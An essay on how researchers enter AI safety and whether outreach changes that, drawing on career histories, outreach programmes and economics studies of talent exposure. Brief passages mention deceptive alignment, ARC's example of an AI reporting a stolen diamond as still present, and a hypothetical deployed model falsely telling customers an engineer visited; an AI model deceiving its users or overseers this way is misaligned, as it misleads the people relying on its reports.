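Christiano's best-known work is on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He told Patel that this work was "mostly a case of acceleration", because he more or less expected someone to do it eventually. If he is right, even an exceptional researcher's value to the field lies partly in getting work done sooner. He thought his later attempt to define what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour was different, because it was strange enough that it might never have happened without him.

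Ngo puts Dai and Christiano in the first two of his four waves of entrants. He published a full list of names only for the first wave, and gave examples for the rest:

- **Founders:** Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Scott Alexander, Holden Karnofsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Dai, Shane Legg and Geoff Anders.
- **Old guard:** Christiano, Chris Olah, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.
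- **Safety scalers:** Miles Brundage, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Rohin Shah, Dan Hendrycks and Ngo himself.
- **Newcomers he respects:** Leo Gao, Sahil, Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland.

Hobbhahn has described in some detail how he entered AI safety, so his case can help test Ngo's rule that people who need social proof are seldom clear thinkers.

### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn's path into the field began in his first week at university in 2015, when someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then went on to a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then paused his PhD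 and joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. He saw nobody building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research.

Hobbhahn repeatedly describes being influenced by other people's approval. He says that people he looked up to early on nudged him towards AI safety because they thought it was important. Before the grant, he worried about money and about giving up a stable career. Afterwards "there was no excuse anymore", and he was encouraged that somebody thought he was good enough to bet money on. Several people in the San Francisco Bay Area, including his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, supported the idea of starting Apollo even though it might fail. If Ngo is right to respect Hobbhahn's work, then at least one person whose work deserves respect benefited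 from the kind of reassurance that Ngo now treats as a bad sign.

Hobbhahn is most definite about MATS, saying that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it. MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he found Apollo's first members there. But it did not bring him into the field, because he had been preparing for years and was already doing safety research. The formula given earlier, which multiplies the value of a person's work by the rise in their chance of entering, would therefore put the effect of MATS on him at zero. That formula wrongly treats the value of the work as fixed. If the value is v without the programme and w with it, the gain from one person is p × w − q × v, where p and q are the chances of entering with and without the programme. For someone certain to enter either way, the gain is w − v, which could be large for a person who founds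 an organisation instead of finishing a PhD.

Hobbhahn might well have come across *Superintelligence* without the gift in 2015, since it was a bestseller and he was interested in minds and machines. He would probably have stayed in the field as a researcher without MATS. Somebody else might have started testing models for deception, perhaps a year or two later.

### Neel Nanda and the seven years after a novel

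Neel Nanda found the field's ideas when he was too young for any fellowship. At 14 he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp where he absorbed ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people from the community. ESPR grew out of SPARC, an American camp for mathematically gifted students that Christiano helped to found. At Cambridge, Nanda made friends through the effective altruism group and began to feel that he should perhaps act on these ideas in his career.

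He still thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague" and was fairly sure he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year changed his thinking. He realized he had been too perfectionist in trying to be sure he wanted to do this for the rest of his life, when he could simply gather information. The call also connected him with people doing the work, including experiments at AI companies, which gave him a much clearer picture of it. He already knew some of these people but had "lacked the agency/inspiration" to approach them himself.

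When he finished his degree in 2020, the pandemic had made a master's course unappealing, and he still came close to choosing finance and accepting the offer from Jane Street. He decided that he was being too cautious and spent a year on three safety internships. He judged the first, in theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, "kind of useless" in terms of impact. The second, at DeepMind, made safety research feel like a real career. He describes the third, a remote internship with a centre at Berkeley across an eight-hour time difference, as a bit of a mess. Anthropic then offered him a job, and under Olah he found that interpretability suited him very well. He says it was "pretty overdetermined" from then on that he would stay.

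Nanda found the field through writing, years before any career adviser spoke to him, which supports Ngo's view. But about seven years passed between the novel and the first internship, and for much of that time he was heading for a trading firm. Removing only the call might have changed little, since he already knew some of the people. Without the camp, the student group and the call, he would probably have gone into finance, at least for a while. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 might have drawn him back, but by then he would have had a well-paid career to give up and missed the chance to learn from Olah at Anthropic. This is a guess, but by his own account the decision was close, so a small push could have changed it.

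Nanda's story also suggests that people able to do excellent research may lack the initiative to find the field on their own. He had plenty of ability, but says he was short of initiative at 19 or 20.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read the same novel at school and had a similar delay. He did not expect advanced AI to arrive soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020, during a physics PhD in Australia. By then his interest in catastrophes had moved from climate change to nuclear winter, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, turned it to AI. Two research organisations rejected him before he joined the MATS pilot. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he ranked his university's effective altruism group first and the Harry Potter novel fourth.

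### Students who had already noticed the danger

Adam Kaufman and Max Nadeau come closer to Yudkowsky's ideal of people who see the problem without a prompt. Kaufman knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. Nadeau was already concerned but didn't know that the field existed. Neither was doing anything about the problem when he arrived at Harvard.

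Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he grew more convinced that the problem was urgent. He got talking to Buck Shlegeris at a retreat and then did MATS, which led to a job at Redwood Research. He thinks that being around smart people who planned to work on AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to consider it seriously. He imagines that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

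Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, so he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to human survival. He says it mattered most that the students who went on to run the group picked him out and kept telling him to apply for things. Their encouragement made him much more likely to attend an interpretability bootcamp, and he then applied for an internship at Redwood. This was closer to the targeted outreach that Ngo favours than to mass recruiting, although it was other undergraduates who judged his talent.

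Kaufman and Wu describe these contacts as "fairly" or "pretty" counterfactual, so either might still have entered later by another route. Kaufman already feared superintelligence, and the models were improving every few months, so he might have gone looking for the field within a year or two. Wu's case is harder to judge, because he says other people's belief in him kept him from getting lost, and gifted students who drift away at 19 usually find something else they are good at.

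### Scientists who already knew the argument

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, came to AI safety without a student group. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, included a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. But he began warning the public only in 2014, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre where Nanda later interned. He was eminent, had a secure job and had raised the question by himself, but he still took about two decades to make it his main work. A good argument from a colleague in the late 1990s might have shortened that delay, although AI was then so far from human ability that the argument might also have achieved nothing.

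Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI after the company approached him. By 2019 he already knew the argument for alignment research well enough to explain it in his *Book Review* of *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists. He has said that he stayed out of the field earlier partly because it had neither experiments nor a mathematical theory to test ideas against. An introductory course could have taught him little. Without OpenAI's offer, he would probably have continued working on quantum computing and commented on AI from outside.

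The most eminent scientists to change their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Both had heard the arguments years earlier. In 2015 Hinton talked with Bostrom at a meeting in London and said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was pessimistic about how governments would use it, but admitted he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Bengio took part in the 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers drew up principles for beneficial AI.

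Both researchers mainly changed their minds about how soon AI would match or surpass people. In early 2023, while comparing digital systems with brains at Google, Hinton came to think that digital systems might be better at learning. Thousands of copies of a model can share whatever each of them learns, which people cannot do. He was also impressed that one of Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny. He left Google that May so that he could speak freely, and said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

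In the months after ChatGPT's release, Bengio reconsidered how soon human-level AI might arrive. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In July he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away, when he had previously expected it to take decades or even centuries. He then moved his research towards safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit.

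Hinton and Bengio fit neither view well. Both knew the arguments for at least six years before acting on them, so a lack of exposure did not keep them out. Their brilliance did not lead them in either while they believed that human-level AI was far off. Progress in AI changed their minds. It would probably have alarmed Hinton even if nobody had written about the danger, because his reasons came from his own comparison of brains and machines. The existing literature may have saved Bengio more time, because he could move from worry to a research programme without having to invent the subject.

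Six years is still a long delay. If someone had persuaded Bengio in 2017, he would have worked on safety throughout the development of large language models. Ngo doubts that most of the eminent converts reason clearly about AI, so he might think the delay mattered little. That criticism is harder to apply to Bengio, who changed his research as well as his public statements.

### The years between hearing and acting

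Eight of these histories have dates firm enough to compare. The first date column gives a year by which each person certainly or very probably knew of the danger, so the actual delays may be longer.

| Person | Knew of the danger by | Began work on it | What seems to have prompted the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai | 1994 | 2002 | Reading and online discussion |
| Russell | 1995 | 2014 | His own reasoning |
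| Christiano | 2010 | 2010 | His own reasoning and online discussion |
| Nanda | about 2013 | 2020 | A camp, a student group, an adviser and internships |
| Hobbhahn | 2015 | 2022 | A grant and the people around him |
| Hinton | 2015 | 2023 | Progress in AI |
| Bengio | 2017 | 2023 | Progress in AI |
| Aaronson | 2019 | 2022 | An invitation from OpenAI |

The median delay is seven years. All eight came across the idea without a training programme, as Ngo's supporters would predict, but only Christiano seems to have acted on it straight away. For the others, the hard part was deciding that the problem was urgent, that they could contribute, or that they could afford to try. Organised outreach can help with the last two, and did for Nanda and Hobbhahn.

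The comparison is flawed because the table could not include people who never came across the idea, or people in Nanda's position who took the trading job. Vinge is a rare known example of someone who saw the danger but stayed outside the field, and his case is known only because he was famous for other things.

Even so, we could learn a lot from career histories if someone collected them properly. Suppose, using the invented chances of entry from earlier, that 90 of 100 exceptional people would enter without outreach and 92 with it. Then only two of the 92 entrants, or 2%, would owe their entry to outreach. If 10 would enter without it and 40 with it, 30 of the 40 entrants would, or 75%. We could easily tell these two cases apart from a random sample of 20 exceptional entrants, provided that they knew what they would otherwise have done. But we couldn't learn from the sample how many people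 the field had missed. The share would also be 75% if two people would enter without outreach and eight with it, even though 92 of the 100 would still be doing something else.

The available career histories are far from a random sample. Bergal chose people who she thinks are doing high-impact work and who had started within about the past five years. She asked what had been most important or most counterfactual for them, which invites people to name a turning point. The reader who counted "0" impressive people in need of outreach chose a different group and did not name them. Both reached conclusions they already believed, and nobody has drawn up a list of exceptional researchers and then asked about their careers.

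Hindsight also distorts these accounts. Nanda knows that interpretability turned out to suit him, so the events that led him there look decisive, and his plan to go into finance looks like a mistake he narrowly avoided. If he had become a happy trader, he might remember his call with 80,000 Hours as just a pleasant half-hour. Nadeau calls his invitation to a 2022 workshop "extremely random". He went for what he thought would be three days, met someone who offered him a teaching post at a machine learning bootcamp, and stayed for six weeks. He was able, interested and already in touch with AI safety people at Harvard, so he would probably have had another chance without that invitation, though his account can't include it because it never happened.

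Dai has thought harder than most about why his career went as it did. He considers skill, luck and freedom from the usual pressures, and arrives at a plausible answer but isn't sure of it. Other researchers' shorter accounts of their careers deserve at least as much doubt.

### A world without the founders

Most of the younger people in these histories read something by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or writers close to them. If the ideas would have spread without the founders' writing, the field might have drawn much the same people a little later.

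A writer on LessWrong explored the opposite possibility by imagining a "quiet" timeline in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the future heads of the AI companies. Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Large language models still arrive, but later, as dull products inside cloud computing companies. Businesses use them to answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. When the models misbehave, engineers treat it as an ordinary fault. One telecoms company's system closes complaints by telling customers an engineer has already visited, and the company apologises and moves on. Spending then rises very quickly because the hardware has improved in the meantime. By 2028 safety looks urgent, but people have already handed much of their infrastructure to systems they do not understand.

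The writer admits that a story is not evidence, but uses it to challenge the assumption that removing the founders would have given the world more time to make AI safe. In the story, progress starts later and then goes faster, and far fewer people pay attention to the risk.

One critic thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like the real one than the writer supposed. The critic guessed that AI in 2025 would be six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in the lead and less work on alignment. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy courses and science fiction, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and well-known futurists were predicting when computers would overtake people. The critic thought Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and funders had sped things up slightly. The writer replied that people who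 argue this way assume technology is predetermined, and pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades when nobody was excited about it.

They disagree mostly about AI companies and less about safety, since both expect fewer people would have worked on alignment. The critic's examples explain why many people would have thought about intelligent machines, but films about robot uprisings had been popular for decades without producing alignment researchers. The writer also notes that some smart people still dismiss language models as mimics after years of hearing the arguments, so progress alone might not have persuaded everyone.

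Russell and Hinton are evidence that at least some exceptional scientists would have become worried on their own. Russell asked what success in AI would mean before the first AI safety institutions existed, and Hinton became alarmed by watching the systems improve. Without the founders, though, a scientist alarmed in 2023 would have had no body of research to build on, and a student like Wu would have had no dining-hall group to join. Exceptional researchers might still have arrived about when Hinton and Bengio did, but with a decade of groundwork left to do.

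It is now almost impossible to learn how many researchers would have worked out the danger from AI for themselves. One participant in the discussion observed that anyone capable of doing so has probably already picked up Yudkowsky's ideas, directly or through someone else.

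## Deliberate attempts to reach exceptional people

Recruiters who choose whom to approach can keep a list of those people and later find out how many did nothing in response, which career histories can't show. If outreach changes what exceptional people do, the change should be easiest to see in projects that picked their audience for ability. Several such projects have run since 2019, but none of those below seems to have published a comparison with similar people it did not reach.

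Some of these projects tried to interest people who were not thinking about AI safety. Others offered money to anyone willing to work on it, which may mostly attract people already interested. A grant can still change a career, as Hobbhahn's did, but grant programmes are weak evidence about whether able people would have heard of AI safety, or cared about it, without outreach.

### A novel as an olympiad prize

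The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants meant to protect humanity's long-term future. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), it recommended spending $28,000 on copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the Yudkowsky novel that Nanda and Kidd read at school. The organisers of two mathematics contests, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg, would give the book as a prize to 650 contestants, at about $43 per contestant.

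Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the fund's reasoning, thought that the contests select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants were also young enough to change direction, since most had not yet chosen a university. He called the team the weakest part of the argument, because he did not know the applicant and had received no strong endorsement of him. He was somewhat reassured because he believed the team was coordinating with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel. The leader of that printing has since said that they did not coordinate.

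A private donor paid for the books instead of the fund, before CEA, which had to approve the fund's grants, had made a decision (the fund's *April 2019*, 2019). The pandemic then prevented the 2020 olympiad from meeting in St Petersburg. Nobody seems to have published how many copies reached contestants, how many contestants read the book, or what they did afterwards. Nobody can say whether the gift produced an exceptional researcher, though even one would have justified its cost many times over.

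A critic objected at the time that the recommendation felt right but lacked evidence. Habryka favored mathematics contests over engineering ones partly because contestants inspired by the book could go on to the SPARC and ESPR summer camps. The book was therefore meant as a first step toward the camps, and a follow-up could have checked whether any contestants went on to attend them.

The leader of the Russian printing has since run a larger book project without money from effective altruism. The project has contact details for about 1,500 current and former students who won international or Russian olympiads and received the novel, some with *The Precipice* or a book by Stuart Russell. More than 60 of them won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. The only follow-up was an email telling some who were still at school about Atlas, a fellowship for teenagers,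 and a couple of them became fellows. The organiser has no time to do more and has asked others to take over.

Two former mathematics medallists disagreed about the idea. One, who had come to AI safety partly through reading the novel ten years earlier, thought contacting the recipients was very sensible. The other doubted that medallists were an especially useful audience and that the novel was worth giving to possible alignment researchers. The organiser's impression is that almost everyone of Russian origin in AI safety came to the field through the book. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that posting copies works, because the students in this project asked for theirs and some had already read it.

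### The camps, and why Atlas closed

SPARC, the American camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, and its European offshoot ESPR teach clear thinking and introduce students to people from the rationalist community. Habryka visited SPARC events and found the students altruistic, helpful to one another and ambitious about improving their thinking and the world. That made him optimistic about reaching more people like them. But the teenagers who apply may already have these qualities, so the camp may not have instilled them.

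Neither camp appears to have published how many of its former students work in AI safety, or to have tracked the applicants it rejected. Nanda, who attended ESPR, is an impressive example, but he already knew the ideas from LessWrong.

The Atlas Fellowship was a more expensive attempt to find exceptional teenagers. According to its website, it ran five 11-day programmes in 2022 for 111 students from 18 countries. For 2023 it offered up to 100 fellows a $10,000 scholarship and a free 11-day programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, and up to 100 finalists $1,000 and a book. By July 2022 Atlas had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. The website's *November 2023 Update* (2023) announced that the fellowship was closing.

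AI safety was only part of the Atlas programme. When Atlas invited applications for its second year, it listed the risk from human-level AI as an elective, alongside game theory, poverty and climate change, though it promised on its website to focus especially on AI that year. A fellow who went on to do excellent work against poverty would have been a success for Atlas, even without contributing to AI safety.

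Atlas chose students through a short application, a longer written one and interviews. It looked for intellectually able, curious students who liked evidence that challenged their opinions and who pursued their own solutions without being told to. Ngo's supporters expect similar traits to bring people into the field without help. If they are right, a programme that gets better at choosing such students will change fewer of their careers, even as its list of alumni becomes more impressive.

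In November 2023 the co-founder Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons for closing Atlas. He had hoped to expand it to hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to support that. (The Future Fund had collapsed a year earlier with the business of its main backer, Sam Bankman-Fried.) Atlas had also been less successful than he had hoped at getting exceptional young people to take on ambitious projects aimed at large problems. And the staff now thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

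Vollmer wrote that the team had evaluated the programme's effects thoroughly, but the website offers only testimonials. In one, a fellow from Singapore credits Atlas with inspiring him to help draft a proposal for an international agency to verify what countries are doing with AI. The admission of disappointing results is more credible than the praise, since organisations rarely have a reason to understate their success, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what results Vollmer had hoped for.

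The verdict also came early, only 17 months after the first summer programme began. An evaluator who looked at Nanda 17 months after ESPR would probably have seen a Cambridge mathematics student heading for finance. Someone who was 17 at Atlas in 2022 is about 21 now, so most of the fellows' careers have barely started.

### Ninety-seven conversations with machine learning researchers

Established researchers can contribute much sooner than teenagers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 established researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and discussed them with each researcher. According to *Interviews*, the project's archive, Gates selected 92 at random from people who had submitted work to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from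 recommendations.

The people who agreed to talk were not a random sample. Gates paid them and did not mention AI safety in the invitations, and recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited replied. Gates thought this favoured sociable people with time to spare who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. Leaving out AI safety was a good choice, because the invitation did not attract only people who already cared about it.

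*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reported that 76% of interviewees had already heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Only 13 of the 55 people with a recorded answer were potentially interested in working on alignment, and Gates had tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments. Nearly all 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific problem or some incentive.

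Those who weren't interested often said that the problem wasn't theirs to solve or that they were too far from the forefront of this research. Many researchers also assumed that society, the leading companies or governments were already dealing with it. Wei Dai had made a similar mistake in 1994.

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so the sudden public interest in AI that followed can't explain their answers. But they were reporting to the person who had interviewed and paid them, and Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed. The published results also don't show whether any of the dozen moved into alignment research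 or, for instance, only read some papers.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reported that none of the people who did something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Interviewees' views on the arguments and their forecasts for AI did not help predict who would be affected either. But people who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

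Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Those who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, which combines how much researchers publish with how often others cite them. This fits the idea that abler people accept the arguments more readily, but Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and some would look strong by chance. Accepting the arguments was also not enough to bring these researchers into AI safety, since they were still doing other work when Gates approached them.

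Very few of the 97 can have been exceptional in the relevant sense, because thousands of people submit papers to these conferences. The most obvious candidates were the five recommended experts, who were generally senior people at particular organisations. Gates had interviewed 86 people for a formal academic study and published transcripts for another 11, including those five. The follow-up went to 86 people, probably those in the academic study, so there may be no record of how the experts responded.

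### Arkose's calls to the same profession

Gates went on to found Arkose, a nonprofit that held similar conversations to recruit people. *Arkose is Closing* (Arkose, 2025) reports one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Staff explained the risks, discussed research close to the person's own, and suggested jobs, grants or people to meet. They arranged 179 of the calls by emailing people who had papers at leading conferences, of whom 2.3% responded.

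The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Arkose $683,000 in 2023. That is about $2,200 for each of the 311 people, including setup costs. Arkose expected further calls to cost about $1,000 each. It hoped to reach people who would otherwise have had no contact with AI safety, and it largely did. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it had emailed directly knew nothing about AI safety before the call, and another 25% had only a vague idea.

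Arkose's figures are some of the best evidence against the claim that able people will naturally come across AI safety. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, many published machine learning researchers had not encountered the field. However, Arkose had filtered its list for people likely to benefit from a call, so the share of the whole profession who had not encountered it may be lower. The figures are also weak evidence about the very best researchers, who might be better informed and less likely to answer an unexpected email.

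Of the people Arkose spoke to, 52% gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to if none of the others would have said the same. In an earlier set of 115 responses, the most common estimate of the acceleration was one to three months, given by 42 people. Three said their path had changed so much that they couldn't estimate it.

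If the 42 each gained two months, they gained seven years in total. At Arkose's rate, the 223 calls made by then would have cost $223,000, or about $32,000 for each year gained, which is less than a researcher's salary. But people who have just finished a friendly call are guessing at what they will do, and "involvement" might mean reading papers.

Later results would be more informative. Of the first 12 people to answer Arkose's six-month survey, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. A reader later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications. Arkose replied that it could not easily share individual successes for privacy reasons, but it posted a graph of the six-month answers.

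Arkose closed because it ran out of money. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but most gave little or no explanation for turning it down. Arkose guessed that they might fear that a poor first conversation would put senior researchers off the subject. It had also begun to run short of good prospects. The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Gates handed over leadership, partly because staff had contacted the most promising people first and partly because calls from Britain suited American researchers less well.

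### A prize for ideas

A prize for good work resembles the only kind of payment that made Yudkowsky slightly more hopeful, though he had much larger sums in mind.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. In ARC's standard example, an AI uses a camera to guard a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tricks the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone but still report what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that for every training method its staff had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model would give bad answers despite knowing better.

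The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. In the first round, it paid $70,000 to eight of the 25 entrants, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

These figures show that a modest sum can draw many people to a hard, abstract problem for a few weeks, but not who was new to it. Entrants had to hear about the contest and work through a demanding technical report, so many were probably already following the field. ARC named the first eight winners, and anyone could look up what they did before 2022 and what they do now, but nobody seems to have published the results. If most were already in the field, the prize money bought their ideas and attention but recruited few people.

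### Grants for professors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to attract established researchers with much larger sums. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, invited both experts and beginners to apply. The institute said in its call for proposals that the problem needed researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". It also concentrated on areas it thinks the existing safety community underrates, as it explained in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*.

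The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

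The institute hasn't said how many grantees were new to alignment. One grant went to LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, had already moved his research to safety. Other grantees look more like newcomers. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both leading economists, will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy on how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and another he shares with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari.

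A grantee's discipline is a poor guide to whether the grant changed anything, because an economist may have been thinking about alignment for years and a computer scientist may have started last summer. Researchers can also describe work they were already doing as alignment. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes models easier to predict and steer. The project might be very useful, and Gates's interviewees asked for concrete problems like this, close to their existing work. But the gain to AI safety is the difference between this project and what Silverstein and Ganguli would have done with the method anyway.

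It is too early to know whether the grantees will stay in AI safety, since the institute announced the awards only in February 2026. Academics often follow funding, and some may leave when the money runs out. The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August a similar programme was unlikely that year, according to the project's website. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

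### What a fair test would have needed

Most of these organisations had a suitable comparison group within reach, or could have created one cheaply.

| Effort | People to compare with those reached | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad books | Contestants at a similar olympiad that gave no books | Contestants who found the novel anyway |
| SPARC and ESPR | Applicants near the cut-off, with places drawn by lot | Any effect on the strongest applicants, who would all get in |
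| Atlas | Finalists who received $1,000 and a book | Any effect of the application and the book |
| Gates and Arkose | Researchers who agreed to talk but had to wait a year | Effects that take longer than the wait |
| ARC's prize | Entrants who narrowly missed a prize | The effect of hearing about the problem |
| Alignment Project | The 41 shortlisted teams that got no grant | The effect of the call on people's interest |

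The comparisons for ARC and the Alignment Project would measure how money affects people who have already applied. To learn whether a call brings in newcomers, the organisers could check what each applicant had already published on the subject. They could also advertise in only some university departments, chosen at random.

Researchers can recruit enough exceptional teenagers for a randomised trial. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) describes a trial of advanced mathematics training with 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries, whom national olympiad organisations had nominated. The trial studied learning, not career choice, but researchers could test an AI safety camp in the same way.

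Suppose such a trial invited half of its 620 students, and ten years later 10% of those invited worked in AI safety, compared with 5% of the others. The trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Even a well-run follow-up comparing 100 Atlas fellows with 100 finalists would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of that size.

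The organisers would also have to record each student's ability at the start to analyse the best separately. The top tenth would be 62 people, 31 in each half. If outreach raised their chance of entering from 10% to 40%, about 12 of the 31 invited would enter, compared with three of the others, and chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. If it raised their chance from 90% to 92%, nearly everyone in both halves would enter. One trial could therefore distinguish these two extremes, at least for people who are exceptional at mathematics, though they might not be the same students who turn out to be exceptional at AI safety.

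## What other sciences show about talent that is never exposed

Nobody has run a trial like that for AI safety. But economists have followed millions of American children and thousands of young mathematicians into adult life. Unlike surveys of AI safety researchers, their studies include people who went into something else. They suggest that fields lose some of the people who would have been best at them, partly because those people never met anyone who did the work.

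### Growing up around inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked US patent records to tax returns. It counted anyone named on a patent or patent application as an inventor, which gave 1.2 million people. Its analysis of childhoods covered 16.4 million Americans born between 1980 and 1984, about 35,000 of whom had become inventors. Eight in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, ten times the rate for children from families with below-median incomes.

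Ability seems to explain only part of this gap. Among children at public schools in New York City, differences in third-grade mathematics scores, from about age eight, accounted for less than a third of the gap between children from the richest fifth of families and the rest. Among the top 5% of scorers, children from the richest fifth were more than twice as likely as the others to become inventors. Eighth-grade scores accounted for nearly half of the gap, perhaps because poorer children had fallen behind by then, or because later tests measure ability better.

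Bell and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to exposure, meaning contact with someone who works in innovation, such as a parent or neighbour. To separate exposure from inherited talent, they looked at which of 445 narrow classes of US patents people invented in. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented mainly in their father's class, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most closely related class. A child might inherit a talent for electronics, but probably not one that covers amplifiers and excludes antennas. Girls were also more likely to become inventors if they grew up in areas with more female inventors, while the number of male inventors made little difference.

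This is good evidence that exposure affects which field people choose, but those people might have invented something even without it. To check, the researchers studied children whose families had moved once to another part of the country. If families who move when a child is 5 are otherwise like those who move when a child is 15, any difference between the children should come from the extra ten years in the new place.

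Children who moved to a high-innovation area earlier were more likely to become inventors. Moving a child from an area at the 25th percentile for inventors per head, like New Orleans, to one at the 75th, like Austin, would raise the child's chance by 37%. Because the chance is very small, that amounts to four or five extra inventors per 10,000 children. The estimates also imply that about three-quarters of the correlation between an area's patent rate and its children's chance of becoming inventors is causal. Comparisons between siblings gave similar estimates but were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

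### Why exposure could matter more than pay

The same team then asked whether a country that wants more innovation should pay inventors more or expose more people to inventing. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, found that the top 1% of inventors earn more than 22% of all inventors' income. Inventors with the most cited patents also tend to earn the most, so the researchers treated income as a rough guide to an invention's value to society. They built these facts into a model of how people choose a career:

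1. Each person either has exposure to innovation, with probability λ, or doesn't. People without it never consider inventing, whatever it pays.
2. Anyone can earn a fixed wage in another job. An inventor's income is proportional to ability multiplied by luck. Both follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve in which the share of people with ability above some level *a* is 1/*a* raised to the power β. The closer β is to 1, the more of the total belongs to a few people.
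3. People know their own ability when they choose, but not how lucky they will be. Those with exposure choose the career with the higher expected utility. This is an average over the possible outcomes, in which an extra dollar usually counts for less the richer the person already is.
4. There is therefore a cut-off. People with exposure become inventors if their ability is above it and take the other job if it is below.

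If τ is the tax rate on inventors' incomes and ∝ means "is proportional to", the model gives two results:

number of inventors ∝ λ × (1 − τ)^β

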